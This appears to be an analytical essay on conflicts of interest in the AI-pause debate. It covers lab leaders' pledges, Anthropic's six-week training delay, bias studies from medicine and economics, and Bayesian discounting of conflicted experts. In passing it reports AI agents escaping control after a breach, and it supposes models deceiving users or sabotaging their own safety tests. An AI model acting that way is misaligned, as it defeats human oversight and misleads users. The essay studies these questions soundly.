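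Amodei presented the plan as a way to slow down without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year*. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. By his own description, then, Anthropic would lose little if everyone did as he asked, so the proposal can't count for much as a sacrifice. That doesn't make it insincere, and the companies would be unlikely to agree to a plan that ruined them.

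Amodei also has reasons to oppose a halt that are unrelated to his shares. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Like Jaime Sevilla, he cares about how soon AI will help the sick. A critic who wants to explain Amodei's opposition to a pause has to separate that hope from his stake in the company, which is hard to do from his public statements.

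Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He also said that listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of concerns about safety, which put the listing off until at least 2027. This looks like a real sacrifice, since OpenAI's staff would have to wait longer to sell their shares freely. But a month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees that the company might list in 2027, or sooner if business kept improving, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, so the listing may have been delayed only briefly, or not at all. Some sceptics thought that both companies had financial reasons to wait, because they were spending so much on computing power. Putting off a listing also doesn't require a company to train its models more slowly.

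OpenAI made a more relevant sacrifice over the summer when it paused training of its own models, which Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to do, according to Axios. The pause delayed the company's work, but OpenAI had just lost control of hundreds of agents and might have had to stop regardless of what its leaders thought about the pace of development.

Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". His companies compete with Anthropic but also rent it data-centre capacity. A rule that slowed the leaders could help xAI catch up, but a fall in demand for computing power would cost Musk a large customer's business, so it is hard to tell whether a slowdown would benefit him financially.

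### Marketing, cover and capture

Such warnings had already drawn suspicion in October 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay comparing AI systems to things that people grow without fully understanding them, and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

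In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the charge was convenient for Anthropic's competitors and for officials who wanted faster development. After years of weighing what companies say about themselves, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but considered the company hypocritical. He argued that a safety-minded company that builds AI makes doing so look acceptable for everyone. People can profit from warnings they believe, so Albergotti's judgement addresses only part of the charge.

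Anthropic gave sceptics more grounds for doubt on 4 June 2026, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier, Hindustan Times reports. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders wrote that a global body should eventually be able to help slow AI development, and the company announced its own filing the same day. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, which is openly hostile to Anthropic, called Anthropic's proposal a pledge that "never has to be kept", because it applied only if every rival joined in.

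According to the marketing theory, a warning that AI may soon build its own successors persuades investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The blog's evidence is that the warnings came close to company events. Amodei's September essay came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his sequel of 30 November came eleven days after the listing. But Anthropic had so many such events that autumn that most dates would have been close to one. Between the two essays it released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its listing documents on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 were within eleven days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had an 86 percent chance of falling that close. The three-day gap in June is harder to dismiss, but a single close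 match is weak evidence of a pattern.

President Trump suggested another reason for distrust by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In answer, the article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Trump's question assumes that a slowdown would bankrupt the companies, which Amodei denies. If the companies would remain profitable under the rules, their leaders could support them without a hidden motive, but that support would not show much courage.

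Companies' private requests may be more informative than their public ones. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, Axios reports.

Anthropic is open to a similar criticism. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, reports that in October the company was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on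 state law. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind or merely responded to criticism. Either way, the draft is evidence that the company could ask for milder rules in private than in public, and it is better evidence of this than any theory about share prices.

### The six-week delay

The closest Anthropic has come to slowing its own development is a delay to its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026),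 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei still described a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

This delay applied only to Anthropic, so it risked the company's lead in a way that a general slowdown would not. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which recovered some of the lost time.

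Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But it also found the delay in the listing documents of 26 October, where Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits, so even this critic believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way. Those documents described the delay as a business risk, though the essay presented it as leadership.

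Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay appeared, and the blog concludes that investors saw no cost in a six-week delay. That inference is weak because investors had known about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when it first disclosed the delay, so there was no market reaction to measure.

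At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in revenue every six weeks, and it kept selling its existing models during the delay. If the new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent, a figure invented for this rough estimate, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at listing. If the shares fell by that fraction, a founder with $19.5 billion of stock would lose about $20 million. A pause that halved the share price would cost the same founder nearly $10 billion, about 500 times as much. The estimate leaves out customers Anthropic might lose if a rival took the lead. Still, accepting the smaller loss doesn't show that a founder would accept the larger one.

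Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every company at or near the frontier wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. He also wants compulsory testing, evaluators inside each company and official powers to stop unsafe training. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it can pay for tests and evaluators more easily than a small company trying to catch up. Those two requirements fit Sacks's accusation fairly well.

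The waiting period fits it much less well, because it would most hurt the companies that rely most on AI to build better AI. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that about 80 percent of the gain probably came from the company's own use of AI. If Congress passed the rule, it would slow down the plan Anthropic's investors are betting on.

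OpenAI gave up nothing comparable that day. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems should become and said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but they set no threshold or date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances left it no choice. Evaluators inside the company could help by confirming the original and eventual training dates. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to late October, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and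 alignment work is not good enough by January, but for now Anthropic alone decides what counts as good enough.

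## How can bias be told apart from honest disagreement?

People who give up shares or delay a model show that they mean what they say about AI, but sincere people can still be biased. To judge whether a job or a shareholding has changed someone's opinion, we need to estimate what they would have thought without it. Researchers in medicine and economics have found several ways to do this, and most would also work for opinions on a pause.

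### Doctors and drug companies

In the 1990s, doctors disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of heart drugs. *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) checked authors' published positions against their financial ties. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96 percent had ties to a company that made them, compared with 60 percent of neutral authors and 37 percent of critics. All of the supporters and 43 percent of the critics had ties to at least one drug company, whether or not it made these drugs.

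Those percentages give the chance that someone with a certain opinion has a tie, but a reader usually knows about the tie and wants to predict the opinion. Suppose each of the three camps had 100 authors. Then 193 authors would have ties to a maker of the drugs, and 96 of them, or about 50 percent, would support the drugs. Of the 107 authors without ties, only 4, or about 4 percent, would support them.

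The gap is large either way, but it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may prefer consultants who already like their products, and doctors who like a drug may be more willing to work with its maker. More than a third of the critics also had ties to the makers. A similar study of the pause debate would leave the same doubt about whether money had changed researchers' views.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64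 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

The reviewers also found that sponsored studies had no more of the common flaws in method than other studies, and were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Checking a lab researcher's argument against a pause only for technical errors could therefore miss a bias. It may help more to compare her findings with the conclusions she draws from them. For example, if her tests keep catching a model deceiving its users but her summary says that safety work is on track, she would need to explain how she reached that conclusion.

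Companies may fund trials of drugs that really are better, so the fairest comparison is between trials of the same treatment. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Observable differences between the trials did not explain this, but selective publication of results explained an important part of it.

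Other comparisons of similar trials have found smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. The studies that looked only at who paid found no exaggeration of the treatment's benefits. Those that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial found that high-risk trials exaggerated the benefits by an average of 12 percent, with a margin of error from 3 to 21 percent. Many of the same researchers describe a larger database in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. An early result from it suggests that commercial funding alone may exaggerate benefits by about 10 percent, but this estimate uses only a fifth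 of the data.

If influence matters more than payment, a lab that edits what its researchers say in public should worry us more than one that gives a university a grant and leaves it alone. Room for judgement seems to matter too, and an opinion about a pause involves more judgement than a medical study does. Barrios and colleagues reviewed medical studies of sponsorship and found only a small difference between sponsored and independent work in randomised trials. In observational studies, where researchers have more choices to make, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship.

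### Central banks and their own policy

Economists have studied this kind of bias much less. Barrios and colleagues found only two economics papers that measured it in real research. One found that government-funded studies tend to report larger benefits from government spending. The other concerns central bankers, who are more like lab staff because they are employees rather than outside consultants.

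After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds and other assets to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Economists who worked at the banks wrote much of the research on whether it had succeeded. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies by 116 authors. On average, the studies found that the policy raised a country's output by 1.57 percent when its effect was largest. Studies written entirely by central bankers found an effect 0.72 percentage points larger than those written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country studied and for the number and experience of the authors. Every central bank study found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic studies did.

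To find out why, the researchers traced the careers of the central bank authors and ranked their job titles on a six-point scale. Authors who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. An effect one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. The researchers also surveyed heads of research at 24 central banks. Management always reviewed papers before release at 38 percent of the banks, and often did at another 21 percent. A similar survey would be fairly easy to run at frontier labs, because respondents would describe procedures without having to reveal their opinions.

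The study's most useful comparison involved the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, whose leaders had criticised quantitative easing. The bank's researchers reported smaller effects on output than academics did. If central bank researchers were optimistic about the policy only because people who believe in government intervention prefer to work at central banks, the Bundesbank's researchers should have been optimistic too. The result suggests that researchers lean towards their bosses' views, but it is statistically weak, and sceptical economists may have chosen the Bundesbank because of its scepticism.

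In another test, however, Fabo and colleagues found that central bank researchers were no more favourable to their own bank's programme than to programmes run by other central banks. Few papers studied more than one country, so the test could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result fits a general belief in the policy shared by central bankers at least as well as it fits loyalty to an employer. Fabo and colleagues accept that people with different beliefs may have chosen different employers, and that agreement from colleagues may then have strengthened those beliefs, but they had no direct evidence about either possibility.

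Two other economists, Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek, reran part of the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme results. The gap between the two groups' estimated effects shrank and usually lost statistical significance, though central bankers still described their findings in more positive language. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE*, replied that the extreme results came from competent and influential papers, so there was no reason to give them less weight. They also compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates. Central bankers reported the larger effect at 151, but the difference was not statistically significant at most points.

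The people in this argument had a stake in it. One of the five papers that found the largest peak effects on output was by Weale and Wieladek, and Weale had sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. Three of the four researchers who reported the gap listed a central bank among their affiliations in 2023, so they were criticising research from institutions like their own. None of this helps us judge how much weight an extreme estimate deserves, which is a statistical question.

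### Stakes assigned at random

None of these comparisons can fully rule out that people with different opinions chose different jobs. An experimenter can rule this out by assigning the stakes at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people negotiated a settlement after reading about a legal dispute. In one, about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, the experimenters randomly assigned each participant to the injured side or the side being sued. Participants on the injured side expected a larger court award than their opponents did, although both had read the same material. Because the assignment was random, the participants' earlier opinions could not explain the difference.

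Pairs whose expectations were further apart were less likely to settle, and settlements became more common when the experimenters reduced the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. In one version of the experiment, some participants learned which side they were on only after they had read the case, and their expectations were closer together. If safety researchers behave the same way, someone who studied the arguments for a pause before any lab offered her a job has more protection against the bias than someone who first read them in her second month at a lab.

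The same review describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving judgements of fairness. But real negotiators may exaggerate as a tactic, and nobody assigned them to their sides at random, so the experiments are better evidence that a stake can cause bias in people who don't intend to mislead anyone. The experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a professional with years of experience, millions of dollars in shares and a reputation for careful work.

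Nobody can randomly assign safety researchers to employers, but an experimenter could randomly assign machine-learning students to roles. She could tell half of them that they would advise a lab and the other half that they would advise a campaign group, then give everyone the same briefing on a proposed pause and pay them for accurately predicting what a neutral panel would conclude. A gap between the two groups' predictions would show that the arguments about a pause are easy to read selectively, but not how selectively any particular researcher has read them.

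### What a study of safety researchers would need

The simplest study would be a survey comparing safety researchers' views on a pause by employer. It would have to count safety researchers separately from the engineers and salespeople around them, and protect their anonymity well enough that supporters of a pause would answer. It would also have to distinguish between a six-month pause by the respondent's own company, the same pause by a rival, and a verified pause by every frontier lab. A researcher could consistently oppose the first two and support the third. A researcher who thought a pause would be wise for a rival but reckless for their own company would need to justify the difference by something other than where they work.

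Differences between companies could help, as the Bundesbank did. If equity were the main influence, staff with similar shareholdings should have similar views wherever they worked. If staff mostly follow their leaders, their views should match what their chief executive says and shift when he changes his mind. Anthropic's higher rate of signatures on the July letter fits the second pattern, though selection could also explain it.

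Following the same people over time would help more. Suppose that 45 of 100 safety researchers favour a pause before joining a lab, and 33 do two years later. Suppose also that support falls from 45 to 41 among 100 similar people who applied and narrowly failed to get in. The 4-point fall common to both groups probably came from something everyone could see, such as the collapse of treaty negotiations. Joining the lab would then account for about 8 of the 12 points. These numbers are invented, and a real study would need larger groups for a difference of that size to mean much.

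The remaining 8 points might still not be bias. Some of what people learn at a frontier lab could be good evidence against a pause. They would keep that knowledge after leaving, but the salary should influence them less over time. If former staff kept their new opinion after selling their shares and finding work elsewhere, that would suggest they had learned something, or at least grown used to the view. If they returned to their earlier view, the job would be a more likely explanation. The study would have to include people who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move to another city, because those who resign in protest have already made up their minds.

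The date on which Ruth's shares vest is of limited use for detecting motivated reasoning. Once they vest, she can resign without losing them, but a pause would cost her as much as it would have the day before. If she calls for a pause the following week, she had probably held that view already and kept quiet about it. Her financial reason to deceive herself weakens when she sells. But she chooses whether to sell, and someone who has come to expect a pause has good reason to sell first. Rules that make Anthropic's staff commit to sales one or two months ahead help slightly, because staff must commit before they know the latest news.

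In May 2024, Anthropic made its donation match much less generous for new staff, which created a natural comparison. People hired in the weeks before and after the change were probably much alike, but the earlier group can direct far more money to charity if the share price holds up. If the earlier group were clearly more opposed to a pause, their charitable stake would be a plausible reason. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the time, so the two groups would be small.

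Finding equally expert people with no stake is harder. University researchers may want a job at a lab or access to its models, and Fabo and colleagues point out that academics also face pressure to report strong results because journals prefer them. Former lab researchers who have sold their shares and retired would come close, but the field is young and few people have done so. It may be more realistic to look for experts whose stakes differ. If a Google DeepMind researcher, an academic and a campaigner all expect a pause by one company to fail, no single interest explains their agreement.

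### What the walkout survey could reveal

General surveys of researchers' fears can't be used to answer these questions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, 73 percent reported substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons, 73 percent about AI helping authoritarian rulers control their populations, and 79 percent about the manipulation of public opinion. People with any of these worries could still oppose a pause because they think it would fail. The figures also aren't specific to AI safety researchers.

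*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 project proposal, comes closer by asking what researchers would do. It proposes a pledge under which an employee would stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab promised the same. The labs include Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A secure website would verify signatories' employers and keep their names confidential until enough people had signed. First, a survey would ask lab staff whether they would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, what stood in the way. The survey has only been proposed, so it has no results.

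Varying N would help to separate opposition to a pause from reluctance to go first. Suppose that 5 percent of a lab's staff would stop work alone, and that 45 percent would stop if 500 people at every lab joined them. Then 40 percent are willing to stop, but only if others do too. Outsiders judging by the lab's behaviour would count them as opponents of a pause. Employees who refused however many others signed would have some other reason, and researchers could ask them what it was.

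Refusal would still be hard to interpret because, as the proposal mentions, a walkout could lead to lost income, damaged careers and visa problems. A researcher might want governments to impose a pause but be unable to afford three months without pay. The proposal suggests that a failed pledge would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That seems right, but a failed pledge would be poor evidence that researchers think a pause is a bad idea.

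The pledge has a different problem as a test of safety researchers. A signatory could keep coming to work and refuse to do anything except AI safety projects. Signing might change very little for Ruth, who already works only on safety tests, so her signature would be weaker evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than that of an engineer who trains new models. The website would also publish the number of signatories at each company without naming the companies, for instance 27 at one and 98 at another. This protects people from their employers, but researchers who wanted to compare employers would need permission to analyse the company names privately.

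### A gap of 40 points with nobody biased

Even an excellent survey, if taken only once, would not show why lab researchers and outside researchers answer differently. In the table below, which uses invented data, 100 researchers from each group answer the same question, and each row gives a different history that leads to the same survey results.

| What happened | Lab staff for a pause at the start | Lab staff for a pause now | Outsiders for a pause at the start | Outsiders for a pause now |
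|---|---|---|---|---|
| People chose jobs that suited their views | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Jobs changed people's views | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Some of each | 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

In the first row, 100 of the 200 people favoured a pause as students and 100 opposed one. Thirty of the supporters and 70 of the opponents joined labs, and nobody has changed their mind since. In the second row, job choice had nothing to do with opinion, but on balance 20 lab researchers have since turned against a pause and 20 outsiders have started to support one. In every row, a survey taken today finds 30 percent support inside the labs and 70 percent outside.

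The second row doesn't show which group is biased, either. The labs may have persuaded their staff to reject a good idea, the campaign groups may have persuaded theirs to accept a bad one, or both. Someone who saw only the 40-point gap could blame either side for all of it.

The most important data are the views people held before they took a job, and researchers could collect some of these without a new survey. Many people in AI safety have argued online under their own names for years, so their old posts show what they thought at the time. Asking people to remember would be less reliable, because someone who opposes a pause today may forget that she once had doubts. But people with strong opinions post more, so a study based on posts would reveal little about the quiet majority.

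### Checks for a single speaker

Most readers have no survey to consult and want to know whether to trust one person. They can start by asking whether she would accept the same reasoning if it led to a conclusion she disliked. For example, Ruth might say that her company shouldn't pause because careless rivals would carry on. The same reasoning suggests that her company should skip safety tests, since careless rivals might skip them too, yet she thinks it should run them. She may have a good answer, such as that tests delay the company by a few weeks and a pause would delay it by a year. But if she has never noticed the apparent inconsistency, she probably hasn't examined her argument very carefully.

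Naomi faces the same check. She says that companies should stop building advanced AI because nobody has shown it to be safe. But a long pause might leave a less careful country in the lead, and nobody has shown that a pause would be safe either. She could make the serious reply that extinction, unlike a lost lead, is permanent. A clever person can usually find an answer, so passing this check is only weak evidence of fairness. Failing it is stronger evidence of bias, although people also fail because they are tired, new to the subject or bad at arguing.

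A reader can also ask what would change the speaker's mind. The walkout proposal includes this question for lab researchers, in the form of what future evidence would make them much more likely to sign. "Clear signs of danger" is a poor answer, because the person who gives it will decide later what counts as clear. "I would support a pause if two companies' models sabotaged their own safety tests before 2028" is better, because other people can tell whether it has happened. A condition can also be so extreme that stating it commits the speaker to little. Someone who would support a pause only after AI had killed a million people has in effect ruled one out.

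Conditions for changing one's mind are most useful when people write them down in advance. Oostrom found that registering drug trials before they begin may be an effective remedy for sponsors' bias, since it makes disappointing results harder to hide. A public statement of what would change one's mind works similarly. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a reader could look for lab researchers who had earlier named an escape by AI agents as a reason to stop, and check whether they then asked for a pause. The reader could also look for pause advocates who had said that a few more years without a catastrophe would reassure them.

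The speaker's forecasts offer a third kind of evidence. Everyone gets some forecasts wrong, but an unbiased forecaster should err in both directions. Suppose that Ruth has made ten forecasts about how dangerous AI would be by a certain date, and nine of them proved too reassuring. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of nine or more errors in that direction would be

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

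This calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but they rarely are. If AI suddenly improved faster than almost anyone had expected, that one surprise could skew all ten forecasts, and the nine errors would be little more evidence of bias than a single error. Leo Gao's claim about the forecasts of lab staff needs the same caution. If people without shares had made equally large errors in the same direction, Ruth's equity would be an unlikely explanation for hers.

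All these checks test how someone reasons, and bad reasoning has many causes besides money. Ruth might fail them all because her friends agree with her, or because she formed her opinion at nineteen and hasn't had time to revisit it. The cause may not matter much to a reader who only wants to know how far to rely on her, but it matters a great deal to anyone who plans to accuse her in public.

### The argument over Jaime Sevilla's motives

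A long online discussion about Jaime Sevilla, the Epoch AI director who hopes that AI will help his older relatives, shows how much people can disagree about the motives behind a few posts. Sevilla had explained his beliefs in unusual detail. He expected AI to automate almost all of society by about 2045 and saw a 15 percent chance that it would turn out badly for humans on balance. He worried about concentrated power and people gradually losing control, but wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He supported faster development on the whole, and wrote that he would not endanger his family and the present generation for a small reduction in the chance of AI going extremely badly.

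One participant read this as a plain rejection of concern about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Neel Nanda thought Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce that risk but also had other aims, and that he disagreed with his critics about facts such as which dangers were most likely. Nanda argued that someone can care about two things and still refuse to give up a lot of one for a little of the other. Few people would sacrifice their lives to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, he said, and nobody would conclude that they didn't care about extinction.

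Another participant reread the original posts and found that the whole debate was based on 10 to 20 sentences. He thought they showed fairly clearly that Sevilla cared about the risk, and he offered to bet that Sevilla would say so if asked. But he thought the critics would then question whether that was true. Someone else suggested that Epoch's staff might have no precise aim of the kind under discussion. They might simply think it is good for people to be well informed about AI, much as a donor may give cash to poor families without working out a theory of why.

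The participants were reading the same words, and each interpretation fitted them. The posts are good evidence of what Sevilla believed and of one personal interest he had in the outcome. They can't show whether that interest lowered his estimate of the danger, because we don't know what he would have written if his relatives had been young and healthy. His figure of 15 percent is high enough to suggest that he wasn't explaining the danger away, but someone who expected disaster could say that it should have been higher.

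His frankness also made him easier to criticise. Michael Dickens, whose criticism had started the argument, felt bad about singling out someone who was so open about his motives, and guessed that for every organisation like Epoch at least three others were hiding theirs. He had no way to count them, but anyone who searches public statements for signs of self-interest will mostly find people who admit to it. A researcher who has the same hopes for her parents and never mentions them will look impartial.

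One participant thought it was unnecessary to distinguish bias from honest disagreement. He said he would treat a person politely and rely on them a little less whether they were dishonest, incompetent or too relaxed about the risk. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to listen to, and it avoids accusing anyone of a motive that nobody can prove. It is less useful for deciding whether to hire a researcher or publish her data, because a dishonest researcher, unlike an honest one with a mistaken opinion, may have invented the data.

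## How much should a conflicted view be discounted?

Listeners should discount a conflicted speaker's claims only when they can't check them. If Ruth, the invented model tester, says that a proposed law would not bind foreign companies, listeners can read the law, so her shares don't matter. They should discount her estimate of how far behind the careless companies are, because they have to take it on trust.

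A biased speaker can also mislead people by presenting only the sound arguments for one side. Suppose there are ten sound arguments about a pause, and six of them count against it if it would do harm, but only four if it would do good. Ruth presents three, all against. If she had picked them at random, she would be five times as likely to get three against if a pause would do harm (1 in 6) as if it would do good (1 in 30), so her list would be evidence of harm. If she went looking for three arguments against a pause, she would have found them either way, so the number she found is not evidence for either side. Her listeners can partly correct for this by asking Naomi, the invented campaigner, for her three best arguments.

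An editor at the economics site ProMarket asked in an interview whether a conflict could ever justify rejecting an article whose argument was otherwise good enough to publish. Editors shouldn't reject an article over a conflict if they can check the whole argument, but if part of it depends on data that only the author has seen, they have good reason to ask for the data.

### An invented expert

How much weight a conflicted expert's word deserves depends on how often the conflict decides what she says. The numbers in this example are all invented. An expert without a conflict says "a pause would do harm" in 80 percent of cases where that is true and 20 percent of cases where it is false. A listener who starts at 50 percent and hears her say it should move to

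0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 80%.

Now suppose that a conflict makes her say it regardless in 30 percent of cases, and that she judges as well as before in the other 70 percent. The chance that she says it is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86% if a pause would do harm, and

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% if it would not.

The listener's belief rises only to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.44) = 66%. This is an increase of 16 points instead of 30, so the conflict nearly halves the statement's effect.

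A listener seldom knows whether a conflict has swayed a particular person. If it sways only half the people in her position, and he can't tell which half, he should use 15 percent instead of 30, and his belief rises to 72 percent.

Lab staff often reply that they know more than outsiders. Suppose an insider is right 90 percent of the time when she judges freely, but has the same 30 percent bias. She then gives the answer her conflict favors 93 percent of the time when it is true and 37 percent of the time when it is false, so hearing it raises the listener's belief to about 72 percent. That is higher than the 66 percent for a biased expert with less knowledge, but lower than the 80 percent for an unbiased outsider. With these numbers, the insider's answer is stronger evidence than the unbiased outsider's only if the conflict decides her answer in fewer than one case in seven.

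### When the expert says the opposite

If the expert with the 30 percent bias says a pause would do good, she is judging freely. The chance that she says it is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% if it is true and 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% if it is false. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as for an expert with no conflict. The same statement from a biased insider would count for more, at 9 to 1. Naomi's view would likewise count in full if she said a pause would do harm.

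This result assumes that nothing pushes the expert towards the unwelcome answer. But people can gain from speaking against their employers. Jacob Coxon, for example, gained a huge audience when he gave up his Anthropic shares. Suppose that the hope of admiration makes the expert call for a pause in 10 percent of cases regardless of what she believes, while the conflict still makes her oppose one in 30 percent. Her call for a pause then carries a weight of only about 2.6 to 1. The calculation also requires listeners to know which answer is against her interest, which is difficult when a lab's chief executive asks for a slowdown that would bind his rivals too.

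### A hundred colleagues

Suppose many of Ruth's colleagues also say a pause would do harm. If the 30 percent chance of bias applied to each of them independently, ten such statements would raise a listener's belief from 50 percent to above 99 percent. But they have the same employer, own the same shares and talk to one another. Suppose instead there is a 30 percent chance that the conflict decides everyone's answer, and that otherwise each person judges independently and is right 80 percent of the time.

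| Colleagues who all say that a pause would do harm | Listener's belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 50% |

The hundred colleagues' agreement gives the listener no reason to change his initial view. If a hundred people were each right 80 percent of the time and judged independently, they would almost never all agree, even about something true, so their agreement is a sign that they did not judge independently.

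In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. They took witnesses' error rates from published experiments and assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could then raise the probability of his guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 had this fault, ten matching identifications would be weaker evidence than three. They use this result to defend an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges condemned him.

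They assume that a faulty line-up misleads all the witnesses, although they accept that the police might run it properly for some of them. Bias at a lab is probably uneven too. In the example, a single dissenter would prove that the conflict had not decided everyone's answer, and would make the other 99 much more believable. A real dissenter is weaker evidence, because she may have resisted a pressure that swayed most of her colleagues. The same calculation applies to a hundred campaigners who read the same essays and rely on the same donors.

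Agreement between people with conflicts of interest can also count for more when they agree on something unusual. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, considers two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Two liars would be unlikely to invent the same one, so together the witnesses can be more convincing than the sum of their separate contributions. Agreement that a pause would leave the careless companies ahead is weaker evidence, because many people with a reason to oppose a pause would say that. If a lab engineer and a campaigner separately described the same strange failure in a safety test, bias would be a poor explanation for the match, unless one had heard about it from the other.

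### How much trust readers withdraw

Nobody has measured how often a conflict determines what an AI safety researcher says about a pause. The survey by Barrios and colleagues is a partial substitute, since it measured how much less people trust an economics paper when they learn its author has a conflict. They analysed answers from 1,246 economists, including 469 from elite research networks, and 1,280 members of the American public.

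Each participant read nine short descriptions of findings, seven from economics and two from science. They rated how much they believed each finding, then read a randomly chosen disclosure about its source and said how it changed their trust. The random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the disclosures' effects come from differences between readers.

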